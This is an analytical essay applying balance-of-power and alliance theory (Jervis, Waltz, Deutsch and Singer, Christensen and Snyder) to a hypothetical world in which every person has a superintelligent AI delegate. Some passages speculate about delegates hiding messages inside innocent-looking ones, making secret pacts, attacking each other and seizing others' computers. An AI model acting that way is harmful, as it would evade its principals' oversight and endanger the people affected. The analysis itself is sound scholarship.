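# Balance of Power, Alliances and Chain-Ganging Among Many AI Agents

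## Balance of power, alliances and the idea of an AI delegate for everyone

The balance of power is a distribution of strength in which no actor can dominate the rest. Scholars of international relations also use the phrase for the process in which actors combine to stop any one of them from becoming dominant. Nearly all their work on it concerns states. In the past few years, technologists have begun to describe a future in which every person on Earth has a highly capable AI agent that bargains and makes agreements on that person's behalf. If such agents could also fight, or help their owners fight, two old questions about states would apply to billions of actors: whether many rivals keep the peace better than two, and whether promises of mutual help prevent wars or enlarge them.

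### Power with no government above it

States live in what scholars call anarchy, which means that no authority above them is strong enough to make and enforce rules, not that their relations are chaotic. An invaded state has no police to call, so it must rely on its own forces and whatever help others choose to send.

When one actor grows strong enough to threaten the others, they can balance, which means arming or allying against it, or bandwagon, which means joining it. European states balanced repeatedly against Louis XIV and later against Napoleon. Balancing failed in ancient China, where the other Warring States did not hold together against Qin and it conquered them all. Even where a balance held, historians have judged it very differently. A. J. P. Taylor credited the balance of power with Europe's years of peace between 1848 and 1914, while Edward Mead Earle thought the world spent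 the last quarter-century of that period moving from crisis to crisis towards catastrophe.

Polarity is the number of leading powers, or poles, in a system. A system with one pole is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with three or more is multipolar. Scholars have argued for decades over which kind is most stable. A system can have far fewer poles than actors. The Cold War world, for example, had well over a hundred states but two poles.

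An alliance is a commitment, made in advance, to support another actor in a conflict. States signed 538 alliance treaties between 1815 and 2003, most of them defensive. A coalition is any group that acts together, with or without a prior commitment. Syria, for example, joined the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, though it had no alliance with the United States. This difference affects how wars spread, because an ally promises to fight before knowing what the conflict will be about, while a partner without a prior commitment can decide once the conflict arises.

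### The security dilemma and the first strike

Anarchy can produce fights that nobody wants. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) starts his explanation of how this happens, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. A group of men surround a stag. If they all stay at their posts, they all eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others get nothing. Every hunter's first choice is to share the stag, his second is to catch a rabbit while the others wait, his third is for everyone to chase rabbits, and his last is to wait while somebody else runs. Although they all prefer to share the stag, they may fail to catch it, because each will stay only if he expects the others to stay.

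To see how much trust this takes, suppose a hunter values the four outcomes at 4, 3, 2 and 1, and let *p* be his estimate of the chance that the others stay. Staying is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and leaving is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so staying is better whenever *p* is above one half. Now suppose that a hunter who waits in vain will starve, and lower the value of that outcome from 1 to −97. Staying is then better only if *p* is above 0.99. Jervis regarded the harm an actor suffers by cooperating when the other side does not as the strongest force behind conflict between actors who would both prefer peace.

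A hunt that needs every hunter becomes less likely to succeed as more hunters are added. If each of a hundred hunters independently stays with a probability of 0.99, the chance that all of them stay is about 37 per cent. A coalition against an aggressor can survive a few desertions as long as enough members remain.

International politics adds a further difficulty, the security dilemma, in which many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but burglars, but states often lack such harmless options. Britain before the First World War needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut off German trade and take German colonies. Germany built a fleet too, and the British foreign secretary warned the king that the German army could conquer Britain if the German fleet ever became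 the stronger. Jervis agreed that the German fleet was directed against Britain, but thought the British often overlooked the threat that their own fleet posed to Germany.

How dangerous the dilemma becomes depends largely on the offense-defense balance, which is whether attacking or defending is easier, or is believed to be. Jervis separated two questions within it. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attacking force, which mostly affects arms races. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other's blow. This matters most in a crisis, because it sets the incentive for preemption, which means striking first in the belief that an attack is imminent. (In a preventive war, a state attacks because it fears being weaker later on.) If the first blow is likely to decide the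 war, each side has a reason to strike, and knowing that the other side has the same reason makes waiting more dangerous. Jervis compared this to a police officer in a dark alley, facing a suspect who appears to be holding a weapon. Where defence has the advantage, frightened states can prepare for an attack without alarming their neighbours.

The same balance affects alliances. When states expect wars to be short, they cannot count on finding allies after a war starts, so they recruit them in peacetime. Jervis expected this to push a system towards two opposed camps and raise the tension between them, though he found it hard to say whether war would become more or less likely.

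He also observed in his essay that states are much harder to destroy than people, which is one of the main reasons life among states is not worse than it is. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what a rival intends. Other things being equal, anarchy therefore affects a world of small states more than a world of large ones. It would affect a world of billions of separate individuals most of all, unless their protectors made them much harder to hurt.

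### A delegate for every person

Each person, called a principal, has a delegate, an AI agent that acts for them. The delegate is superintelligent, so it far outperforms humans at practically every kind of mental work. It bargains for its principal over wages, prices or noise, and protects the principal's body, property and data, if necessary against other delegates. It also makes pacts with other delegates, including promises of mutual defence, so coalitions form, shift and dissolve much faster than in human diplomacy. No court can compel a delegate to keep its word, and no police force is stronger than the delegates.

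No such society exists. The proposals that come closest to it each keep some parts of the picture and drop others.

Meta has backed the part about universal access. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a statement of 30 July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out the aim to "bring personal superintelligence to everyone", with each person directing it towards whatever they value. He contrasted this with a view he attributed to others in the industry, that superintelligence should be centrally directed and automate all valuable work. The statement focuses on what one person could do with such a system and does not address what happens when two people's aims conflict.

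OpenAI has a similar goal. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) promised to "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI", or artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability or better. They also made a claim familiar from balance-of-power theory, that concentrated power makes societies fragile and widely shared power makes them resilient. But they wanted central coordination as well as widely shared power, and called for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI efforts and, when needed, slow them down.

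Economists and policy writers have described in more detail what the agents would do. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter from the National Bureau of Economic Research, treats AI agents as systems that "perceive, reason, and act on behalf of human principals". It predicts that they will dramatically cut transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, negotiating terms and enforcing a deal. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle many conflicts privately if transaction costs were low enough.

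*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay by Seb Krier, gives the fullest description of life with delegates. Krier, a policy researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, imagines a "personal advocate" for each person. A delivery truck's agent, planning a route past the home of a child with asthma, would find that the family's agent has put a price on diesel fumes, and would either pay or choose another route. If a factory proposed to raise its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition in a nanosecond and name one collective price.

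Yet Krier still relies on the state to enforce agreements. If the trucking company agrees to the fee and then refuses to pay, a court has to make it pay, and Krier calls that role non-negotiable. He also concedes that someone who means to release a pathogen is not a party to bargain with, and that the agent system could do little about such a person. His delegates therefore operate under a government, and anarchy remains in only two places. The first is the government's own contracts, since no outside enforcer can hold a sovereign to them. Krier proposes public records and automated auditing, which would make a breach more visible and its consequences more serious. The second is relations between states, where there is no court of the kind that the rest of the essay relies on. Krier hopes that the same machinery might one day help with disputes there.

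The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is preparing to fund research on whether technology could do some of the enforcer's work. Its *Scaling Trust* (2026) describes a world of many agents, each a faithful representative with its own private information and objectives, that make contracts with one another "without intermediaries". Cryptography and secure hardware would supply some of the trust that people now get from a platform or a lawyer. ARIA also lists things that agents could do and humans cannot, such as reading another agent's code and simulating its behaviour before making a deal, binding themselves to a future action in a way that others can verify, and hiding messages inside innocent-looking ones.

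These abilities would change the stag hunt. Jervis thought leaders could never bind themselves and their successors to a peaceful course, so even a friendly state might later turn hostile. A delegate that could prove its commitment would remove some of that fear. But it could also bind itself to an ally so firmly that it could not stay out of the ally's war, and hidden messages would make secret pacts easier. All of this assumes that delegates faithfully serve their principals, a problem ARIA leaves to the AI industry.

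*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) describes the largest population of agents, with eight billion humans interacting with hundreds of billions of them and eventually trillions. It proposes something closer to a constitution than to a system of alliances. On the principle that "power must check power", governments would run AI systems to check those of private companies and of other branches of government, and those systems would check the government's in turn.

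The systems people have built so far are much smaller. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 of its employees an agent each and let the agents trade the employees' belongings for a week, with no human intervention once bargaining had begun. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which it randomly assigned people a stronger or a weaker model. The stronger model earned $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. People with the weaker agent did not notice the disadvantage and rated their deals as just as fair as others rated theirs. This suggests that giving everyone a delegate would not necessarily give everyone equal power. The experiment provides no evidence about war, because the agents could only haggle and the people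 they represented were colleagues who met afterwards to swap the goods in person.

### Two questions, and the evidence on them

A larger number of actors could make war less likely, because more of them can join a coalition against an aggressor, or more likely, because there are more possible quarrels and more strangers to misjudge. For AI delegates, the number of independent actors is also uncertain. Krier expects many personal agents to descend from a few common models. If those models' suppliers kept control of them, eight billion delegates could amount to a handful of poles.

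A pact may deter an attacker who expects to face the victim's allies. But if the attack comes anyway, or if an ally starts the fighting, the same pact can draw in actors who had no part in the original quarrel. Scholars call one form of this chain-ganging, in which an actor is pulled into an ally's war because its own security depends on the ally's survival. They contrast it with buck-passing, in which an actor leaves others to stop a threat.

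Seven kinds of evidence bear on these questions, but none comes from a society of AI delegates, which nobody has yet observed. Theories of international relations identify which conditions ought to matter and why, but do not measure how much each one matters. Formal models show exactly what follows from stated assumptions about strength and payoffs, and are unreliable where those assumptions are false. Historians can trace how particular governments came to fight or stand aside, especially in 1914 and the 1930s, but only for a very small number of wars. Statistical studies cover two centuries of alliances and disputes and can find average tendencies, although cause is hard to separate from effect because states often seek allies when they already expect trouble. Experiments with AI agents in alliance games and war games measure how existing models behave when nothing real is at stake. Incidents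 on shared computer systems show what agents have done to one another outside games, but there are few of them and none was designed as a test. Arguments about advanced AI address the delegate arrangement directly, but have to rely on analogy.

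## Theories of whether two powers or many are more stable

Writers on the balance of power long assumed that war becomes rarer and milder as the number of great powers rises above two. Kenneth Waltz argued that a world with two great powers is more stable in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964). Deutsch and Singer gave the older belief a mathematical basis in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964).

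The two sides did not mean quite the same thing by stability. In his early essays Waltz used the word loosely, to cover peace and the competent management of world affairs as well as the survival of the system itself. By 1979 he had narrowed it to mean that a system stays anarchic and the number of its leading powers does not change significantly. Multipolar Europe easily meets this later definition, since it survived the wars of Louis XIV, Napoleon and the Kaiser, which killed millions, and ended only with the Second World War. The bipolar system that followed lasted less than half a century, although its two leading powers never went to war with each other. How long a system lasts therefore does not show how peaceful it is.

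Deutsch and Singer use a fuller definition of stability. According to notes on their article at the blog To Prove Nothing, they call a system stable if it will probably keep its essential features, no nation becomes dominant, most members survive and "large-scale war does not occur". They also asked how safe a single nation was, which is a separate question because a system can remain balanced while a member disappears, as Poland did in the eighteenth century while the great powers around it kept their balance. The condition that most members survive also allows for enormous losses, since in a system of eight billion individuals it could still be met after a war that killed three billion.

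### Waltz's case for two

Waltz's *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) is a short later version of the argument, based on what leaders know and whom they can rely on. When there are two great powers, each knows which state to fear, but when there are five, a government must work out which of the other four is dangerous, and to whom. In 1938, Neville Chamberlain could describe the Czechoslovak crisis as a quarrel among people of whom the British knew nothing. Harry Truman could not say the same about Korea in 1950, because in a contest between two powers each tends to see the other's gain as its own loss.

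When there are only two great powers, neither can also leave a threat for another to deal with. Waltz saw the early Cold War as a series of prompt responses. When communist guerrillas fought in Greece, Truman promised American support to governments under such pressure. When the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, the United States responded with the Marshall Plan and the Atlantic alliance. When the Western powers planned a West German government, the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Waltz worried less about such crises than about their absence, since a crisis occurs only when somebody resists a change. An expansionist government with several possible opponents can hope that they will not unite in time, as Waltz thought the German chancellor Bethmann Hollweg did before the First World War and Hitler did before the Second.

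Each superpower could also defend itself mainly with its own strength, so it could refuse to follow an ally into a fight, and its safety did not depend on guessing whether its allies would turn up. Governments in a multipolar system have to make such guesses constantly. Waltz (2000) added that uncertainty about relative strength multiplies as the number of powers grows, and that the strength and cohesion of coalitions are hard to estimate. Continent-sized states also trade less with the outside world relative to the size of their economies, which gave the United States and the Soviet Union fewer occasions to quarrel.

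Waltz expected two powers to overreact to each other and several powers to miscalculate. He thought miscalculation was much worse because it can let a danger grow until the great powers have to fight over it, whereas overreaction wastes money on arms and may lead to limited wars. This ranking makes more sense for the United States and the Soviet Union than for other countries, because the limited wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions of people outside the two superpowers.

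Waltz thought that nuclear weapons, as well as bipolarity, did much to keep the peace between the superpowers, partly because such weapons reverse the effect of uncertainty. A government facing only conventional weapons can sensibly attack if it will probably succeed, so doubt about whether its opponents will unite encourages it. But if it faces nuclear retaliation, it needs to be sure of success, so even a small doubt deters it. Since the Cold War had two poles and nuclear weapons for nearly all of its length, it cannot show how much each contributed to the peace. Among AI delegates, uncertainty about who would help a victim could likewise encourage or deter an attacker, depending largely on whether the victim or its friends could still do ruinous damage after the first strike.

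### Deutsch and Singer's case for many

Deutsch and Singer began by counting the possible relationships between pairs of actors. A system of *n* actors has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of them, because each actor can deal with *n* − 1 others and *n*(*n* − 1) counts every pair twice. In a large system, doubling the number of actors roughly quadruples the number of pairs. An actor that divides its attention equally among the others can give each one 1/(*n* − 1) of it.

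| Actors | Possible pairs | Equal share of attention for each rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 25% |
| 8 | 28 | about 14% |
| 8 billion | about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | about 0.0000000125% |

On an equal division of the day, a delegate with eight billion rivals would have about 11 millionths of a second for each.

Deutsch and Singer expected the variety of relationships among many powers to soften their quarrels, even if more pairs of powers meant more quarrels. In a bipolar world, every dispute sets the same two sides against each other, until each sees the other as the enemy. With more powers, an opponent on one issue may be a partner on the next. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* (1984) illustrates these cross-cutting ties with Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which fought each other in Yemen in the 1960s but were both hostile to Israel. Wayman also saw that a third party in difficulty on one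 issue could exploit these ties by inflaming another issue to split its opponents or win friends, as the Soviet Union did when it armed Arab states against Israel.

Their other argument is that growth in the number of actors should make the system more stable because each actor has less attention to give any one rival. It assumes that a nation must devote some minimum share of its external attention to a rival before it can move towards armed conflict. If the minimum were 10 per cent, for example, an actor that divided its attention equally could give that much to at most ten rivals. In a system of twelve actors that all did so, each would have eleven rivals, so no pair would reach the threshold.

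However, actors can divide their attention unequally. With the same 10 per cent minimum, an actor could carry on ten conflicts at once by ignoring everybody else. If both sides in a conflict have to meet the minimum, a large system of *n* actors can sustain at most 5*n* conflicts. For 100 actors, the limit is 500 conflicts, or about a tenth of their 4,950 pairs. For eight billion actors, it is 40 billion, which is a minute fraction of all pairs but still enough for every actor to be in ten conflicts. The threshold therefore makes it very unlikely that two particular actors will fight, but does much less to protect any one actor. A surprise attack may require attention only from the attacker, in which case a victim could face far more than ten enemies.

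Deutsch and Singer thought that divided attention would also slow arms races of the kind that the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson had modelled. In Richardson's model, each side adds arms in response to the other's, while the burden of its existing arms holds it back. If two equally armed rivals each add half of the other's stock every year and shed a fifth of their own, both stocks grow by 30 per cent a year. Suppose instead that there are five equal powers, each reacting only a quarter as strongly to each of its four rivals. If just two of them race and the other three do not respond, each of the two adds 12.5 per cent a year and sheds 20 per cent, so the race dies out. But if all five race, each power's reactions to its four rivals add up to the original half, so arms grow as fast as they did with two powers and divided attention does not slow the race.

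Deutsch and Singer conceded that multipolar systems destroy themselves in the long run, even when they follow the rules of the balance of power, but they judged tight bipolar systems to be substantially less stable over both the short and the long run. If stronger powers can eliminate weaker ones and nothing replaces them, the number of powers can only fall. Deutsch and Singer cited the Italian city-states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 in 1300 to 10 in 1527, a loss of just under 1 per cent a year. They hoped that the shift from two powers towards several in the 1960s would give the world time to find a more dependable basis for order. In a footnote, they set aside any radical change in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons, which is a large exclusion for a world where superintelligent agents could design new weapons.

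### Attention when software does the watching

Foreign ministries and cabinets can handle only a few crises at a time, but software can run in many copies. Suppose a delegate needs a millisecond to check on one rival. A single copy would take about 93 days to check eight billion rivals, and a thousand copies running in parallel would take a little over two hours.

Extra computing power does not change the shares in the table, since a delegate still divides its attention among eight billion rivals. But there is little reason to think a software agent must give a rival a fixed percentage of its attention before it can fight. It more likely needs to do a certain amount of work per conflict, and with enough capacity it could do that work for a great many conflicts at once. Deutsch and Singer's restraint would then be weak or absent. Delegates would still face limits on money, energy and physical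 force, which they do not gain by watching rivals, so an attack that needs drones would remain harder to repeat than one that needs only code.

Part of Waltz's argument would also not apply to delegates that can easily follow every rival. According to Wayman, Waltz replied to Deutsch and Singer that divided attention leads to miscalculation. Such a delegate is less likely to overlook a distant threat, but it could still misjudge who will join whom. Five actors can form 26 different groups of two or more, and eight actors can form 247. For eight billion actors, the number of possible groups has more than two billion digits. No computer could examine them all, so a delegate would have to judge from experience which coalitions were likely, as diplomats do.

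### Mixed systems, declining powers and the ease of attack

In 1966, Richard Rosecrance rejected the choice between two powers and many. Haas's *International Subsystems* (1970) summarises the advantages and disadvantages that Rosecrance saw in each. Two powers have frequent crises, treat every event as political and have strong motives to expand. Several powers focus less on any single rival and run fewer arms races, but they have more conflicts, with outcomes that are harder to predict. Rosecrance proposed a "bi-multipolar" arrangement in which two strong powers would limit conflicts elsewhere and several middling powers would mediate between the two. He also held that two powers could never reach a détente, but the United States and the Soviet Union reached one in the 1970s while remaining the two poles.

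Dale Copeland, another American political scientist, argued in the 1990s that Waltz had overlooked what happens when a leading power starts to decline. Such a power may prefer to fight while it can still win rather than wait until it is weaker. In a multipolar system it faces several potential opponents, and even a victory over one could leave it too exhausted to fight the rest, so it will start a major war only if it is much stronger than each of them. In a bipolar system it has one rival to beat, so it may attack even when the two are roughly equal. As examples of bipolar wars, Copeland cited those between Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs. His argument matters for AI because relative strength could change quickly if one developer's systems improved faster than another's. Even if two AI powers were evenly matched, one might attack if it expected to fall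 behind.

Others doubt that polarity is the main cause of stability. Hopf, in *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War* (1991), objected that Waltz's evidence consisted of the multipolar periods before the two world wars and one bipolar period, the Cold War. He instead studied Europe between 1495 and 1559, when polarity changed. According to Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Hopf found that wars were roughly as frequent before 1521 as after. A later exchange between Midlarsky and Hopf, *Polarity and International Stability* (1993), described the bipolar period as marginally more stable.

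Hopf explained the steady level of conflict by the offense-defense balance, which he took to have three components: military technology, whether power is cumulative (meaning that a conqueror can use what it captures to conquer more), and what leaders believe about the advantages of attacking. None of these changed much in 1521, so neither did the danger of war. Hopf used the same theory to reassess the calm of the Cold War, which Waltz had partly credited to bipolarity.

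Cumulative power may be the most important of the three for AI delegates. If an attacker can take over a victim's computers and use them against the next victim, each success makes the next easier, and a system of many small actors could collapse quickly. If captured computers are useless to the attacker, each new victim is as hard to defeat as the last.

Hopf's evidence comes from a single period of European history, which he chose because it separates two explanations that usually coincide. Fearon noted that tests of the offense-defense theory lagged well behind the theory, and that scholars had used the First World War both to generate their ideas and to test them. Manus Midlarsky interpreted Hopf's result differently, arguing that the effect of polarity depends on the scarcity of the resources that states want. If delegates could buy enough computing power and energy, they would have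 less reason to fight over them, however many poles there were.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can then keep the peace with few arms. As attack becomes easier, their welfare falls and then recovers somewhat, even though war is likely when attack is easiest. Welfare here includes the cost of arms, so its recovery does not imply that peace becomes more likely.

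### One power above the rest

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left a single superpower, a case neither side had discussed in 1964. William Wohlforth argued at the end of the 1990s that this unipolar world was both stable and peaceful. The United States was so far ahead that no state could hope to fight it for the leading position, and a coalition against it would have been hard to assemble and easy for it to disrupt. Its lead had largely removed two of the usual causes of great-power war, contests for leadership and mistakes about who is stronger.

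Nuno Monteiro accepted that a world with one great power cannot have a war between great powers, but he argued that it can still have wars among weaker states and wars between the great power and weaker states. In the two decades after the Soviet collapse, for example, the United States bombed Serbia and invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. A small state that defies the great power has no other great power to protect it, so it may feel it must arm itself, perhaps with nuclear weapons, and the great power may attack to stop it. If the great power stays out of a region, the states there have to settle their quarrels without it.

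Part of this disagreement is about what counts as peace. Wohlforth was mainly concerned with wars that could overturn the system, while Monteiro counted other wars too. Among AI delegates, a single dominant AI could make a general war impossible and still leave billions of people with no one to protect them from that AI.

### Counting actors and counting poles

All these arguments concern the number of poles, which is far smaller than the number of actors in a system. *Assumption Testing* (2023), from the Stimson Center think tank, describes one convention for counting poles. A system is unipolar if one state holds half of all power resources, bipolar if two together hold half, and multipolar if it takes three or more to reach half.

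If two of eight billion delegates held 30 and 25 per cent of all power and the others shared the rest, the system would be bipolar, and the relationship between those two would matter more than that between any other of the 3.2 × 10¹⁹ pairs. The system would also be bipolar if many delegates shared a few underlying models and two suppliers could command them. If power were spread equally, four billion delegates would be needed to hold half of it, and the system would have no poles in any useful sense.

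Analysts disagree about how many poles a system has because power is hard to measure and they define great powers differently. The Stimson Center found that three analyses of the world in 1919 classified it as unipolar, evenly multipolar and unevenly multipolar. Copeland treated the war between Athens and Sparta as bipolar, while Wayman treated it as multipolar because both cities depended on their allies' ships or wealth. According to Lawfare, Monteiro counted only states that can act alone and far from home as great powers, which left only the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked whether an actor's rank, its lead over others or its distance from the frontier matters most. Rank alone doesn't make an actor a pole, since even among eight billion nearly equal delegates, one would rank first.

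There is a theory of how a world without poles would work, but little evidence for it. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Nonpolarity* (2008), Richard Haass expected alliances to lose much of their importance in such a world, because they depend on predictable threats and obligations. Actors would cooperate on some issues and oppose each other on the rest, which resembles Deutsch and Singer's cross-cutting ties on a larger scale. However, the Stimson Center saw no clear historical example of such a world, and expected some powers to act as poles within their own regions even where global power was widely spread. Likewise, even if power were spread evenly among AI delegates overall, some might dominate others within their reach.

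Equal actors can also divide into two camps without any of them becoming a dominant power. Wayman distinguished how power is distributed from how states group into friends and enemies. In his account, Europe during the Second World War had several major powers but only two hostile camps. By the early 1970s it had two dominant powers but looser camps, with more ties between them. He expected two dominant powers to keep wars small, because each can leave a reckless ally to face the consequences alone. But he expected two tight camps to make war more frequent, because nobody is left to mediate and members of opposing camps share no interests. If eight billion roughly equal delegates split into two hostile camps, none would be strong enough to do without its allies, and few neutral delegates would remain to arrange a truce.

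## Theories of why allies are dragged into war or leave the fighting to others

Waltz thought that a system with several great powers could go wrong in two opposite ways, with states either following a reckless ally into war or each waiting for another to stop an aggressor. His theory gave no way to tell which to expect. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, objected that a theory that fits any policy and its opposite explains nothing, and they looked for the condition that determines which of the two happens.

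### Allies that cannot afford to stay out

The term chain-ganging refers to convicts shackled together, so that one who falls off a cliff takes the rest with him. When several powers are about equally strong and none could face the opposing side alone, each relies on its ally for much of its safety. If the ally starts a war for its own reasons and loses, its partner will face the same enemies with far less help. The partner therefore fights, even if it cares nothing about the original quarrel. The ally can foresee this, so the partner cannot restrain it by threatening to stay out. Waltz's example was Germany in 1914, which would have stood alone in the middle of Europe if Austria-Hungary had collapsed.

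A state's threat to stay out of its ally's war fails when the state would be better off joining. Let *L* be the harm the state would suffer if its ally fell, *d* the amount by which its help would raise the ally's chance of survival, and *C* what it would lose by fighting. The state is better off joining when *d* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose the ally's fall would do the state 100 units of harm, its help would raise the ally's chance of survival from 20 to 80 per cent, and it would lose 30 units by fighting. Joining would prevent 60 units of expected harm, so any threat to stay out is a bluff. But if the ally's fall would do only 10 units of harm, joining would prevent only 6, and the ally has good reason to believe the threat.

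Near-equality matters because it makes *L* large. A Cold War superpower, by contrast, could lose a small ally without upsetting the balance of power, so Christensen and Snyder thought it should commit resources to that ally only in proportion to the strength at stake. They acknowledged that American and Soviet leaders sometimes did much more, which they attributed to domestic politics and mistaken ideas.

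### Leaving others to pay

Buck-passing also starts with several powers facing a common danger, but each power thinks the others can handle it without its help. A state that fights an aggressor loses lives and money, while stopping the aggressor protects every state it threatened, including those that did not fight. Each state therefore prefers that another state fight. Game theorists study this problem as the volunteer's dilemma.

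Waiting can also improve a state's position if its rivals wear each other down. Suppose three powers have 100 units of strength each, and two of them fight until one conquers the other and takes over what remains. In a long war in which each side loses 60 units, the victor ends with 80, and the power that stayed out is now the strongest. In a short war in which each side loses 10, the victor ends with 180 and can attack the power that stayed out. A government can therefore reason sensibly and still make a disastrous choice if it misjudges how long the war will last.

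If every threatened state waits, the aggressor can take them one at a time, growing stronger each time. According to Christensen and Snyder, by 1941 40 per cent of German steel production came from outside Germany's 1937 borders.

### Firm promises and vague ones

A state can try to manage these dangers through the promises it makes. This is difficult because, as the political scientist Glenn Snyder (1984) explained in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, an ally may abandon a state that offers too little support and entrap one that offers too much.

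| | Firm promise | Weak or vague promise |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of abandonment | Lower, because the ally has less reason to leave | Higher, because the ally may doubt the promise and look for another partner |
| Risk of entrapment | Higher, because the state has bound itself to the ally's quarrels | Lower, because the state can still stand aside |
| Likely effect on the ally | It may grow bolder, since it expects a rescue | It has more reason to be careful |
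| Likely effect on the opponent | It may back down, or feel threatened and arm | It may settle, or see weakness and push harder |

Snyder pointed out that a state deters an enemy by threatening to use force and restrains an ally by threatening not to use it. A clear commitment works better on the enemy and an ambiguous one works better on the ally, but both may hear the same words. The state has to deter the enemy without provoking it and, at the same time, restrain the ally without driving it away. Snyder thought that mixing firmness and restraint could achieve more than either alone, but could also turn out worse, because each listener might misread the message.

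Governments can tell an ally one thing and an enemy another only as long as neither finds out. Delegates could do this more easily if they could hide their messages. But if delegates could read each other's code, as ARIA suggests, staying vague would be harder, and an ally would know exactly how far it could go and still get help. A delegate might avoid part of the dilemma by promising to help only if its ally did not start the fight, provided both could agree on who had started it.

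A state's freedom also depends on who needs whom. Snyder distinguished a state's need for its ally's military help (direct dependence) from its interest in keeping the ally out of enemy hands (indirect dependence). Before 1914, Germany could defend itself against Russia, but perhaps not if Russia had first conquered Austria-Hungary. The stronger ally usually has less direct dependence and more indirect dependence. A weak ally can therefore have considerable influence if it holds something an enemy wants to capture. Among delegates, this might be a large data centre or access to many other people's systems.

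Peh, Park and Paik (2026) note in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* that scholars usually expect the stronger ally to worry about entrapment and the weaker one about abandonment. They argue that a weak ally can face both dangers at once, because it needs its protector and would also suffer if the protector started a war nearby. South Korea was in this position in three crises between the United States and North Korea, in 1993–94, 2002–05 and 2017–18. A weak ally can hardly threaten to leave, but it can argue for caution in private, gather support from other countries, and offer the adversary inducements to negotiate. The owner of a weak delegate protected by a powerful one would have the same problem and the same rather limited ways to deal with it.

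Snyder's model of how such alliances form assumes that states are roughly equal and that none is aggressive, though none can be sure about the others. It also assumes, as does Jervis's account of short wars, that there is no time to find allies once the fighting has begun. He thought this last assumption had been valid only since about 1870, because earlier wars were slower. Delegates could both attack and negotiate much faster than states, so they would need standing alliances only if an attack could succeed before they had time to agree on a response.

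### When allies march and when they wait

Christensen and Snyder found their missing condition in Jervis's work on the offense-defense balance. They argued that in a multipolar system states chain-gang when they believe that attacking is easy, and pass the buck when they believe that defending is easy. When conquest looks quick, partners think an ally may fall before they can reconsider, so they commit themselves in advance and fight from the first day. When it looks slow, they think the victim can probably hold out without help, and that even a victorious aggressor will be too exhausted to threaten them. Another political scientist, Barry Posen, had already made a short version of this argument, adding that leaders who believe that attacking is easy also expect to lose little in a war, which gives them another reason to join.

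The same sums as before show how this works. The figures in the table are invented, and fighting costs 30 units in every case.

| Situation | Harm if the ally falls | Ally's chance of survival alone | Chance with help | Value of joining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital ally, easy attack | 100 | 20% | 80% | 60 | Fight |
| Vital ally, strong defence | 100 | 90% | 95% | 5 | Wait |
| Minor ally, easy attack | 10 | 20% | 80% | 6 | Stay out |
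| Vital ally, attack too fast for help to arrive | 100 | 20% | 20% | 0 | Stay out |

The last row goes beyond their theory and could matter a great deal for AI. If an attack on a delegate were over in a second, its allies could only retaliate. Allies who foresaw this would have to defend one another before any attack came, or strike first when one of them reported that an attack was imminent. A single false alarm could then start a war between coalitions. Attacks that take days or weeks put allies under pressure to join quickly, but let them see who attacked whom.

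The theory concerns what leaders believe, and Christensen and Snyder held that leaders before both world wars were almost exactly wrong. In 1914 they expected quick victories, though defenders had the advantage, and in the late 1930s they expected another stalemate, though attackers had much better prospects. Christensen and Snyder suggested that such errors arise because people generalise from the last major war and because armed forces that escape civilian control tend to favour the offensive. Delegates would not necessarily do better, since nobody would have seen a war between superintelligent agents to learn from. If most delegates ran on a few common models, they might also all make the same mistake.

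The belief that defences are strong does not always endanger peace. In the late 1880s, each of Germany's possible opponents looked too strong to conquer, so Germany attacked none of them. The belief became dangerous in the 1930s because Hitler's opponents held it more firmly than he did. They thought it safe to leave his victims to defend themselves, while he thought he could defeat them one at a time. Peace is at greater risk when potential attackers and potential rescuers disagree about how hard conquest is.

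A state's willingness to help an ally also depends on whose defences are strong. After the Munich agreement of 1938, Neville Chamberlain moved British spending from bombers to fighters, and by mid-1939 he thought a German air attack on Britain would probably fail. According to Christensen and Snyder, this made him more willing to guarantee Poland. In the sums above, an ally's defences reduce the value of helping it, while a state's own defences reduce the losses it expects from helping. AI delegates that were good at protecting themselves might therefore be more willing to protect others.

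Christensen and Snyder limited their claim to places with what they called checkerboard geography, where a state's neighbours are its enemies and its enemies' neighbours are its friends. France and Russia were natural allies because Germany lay between them and each could attack it from behind. Christensen and Snyder expected the pattern to weaken where sea and air power mattered more than armies, and thought nuclear weapons undermined it too because such weapons can reach anywhere. Delegates that fight through computer networks would have no neighbours in this sense and no rear to attack. The theory would apply better to delegates that fight with drones or other machines, since these still have to travel.

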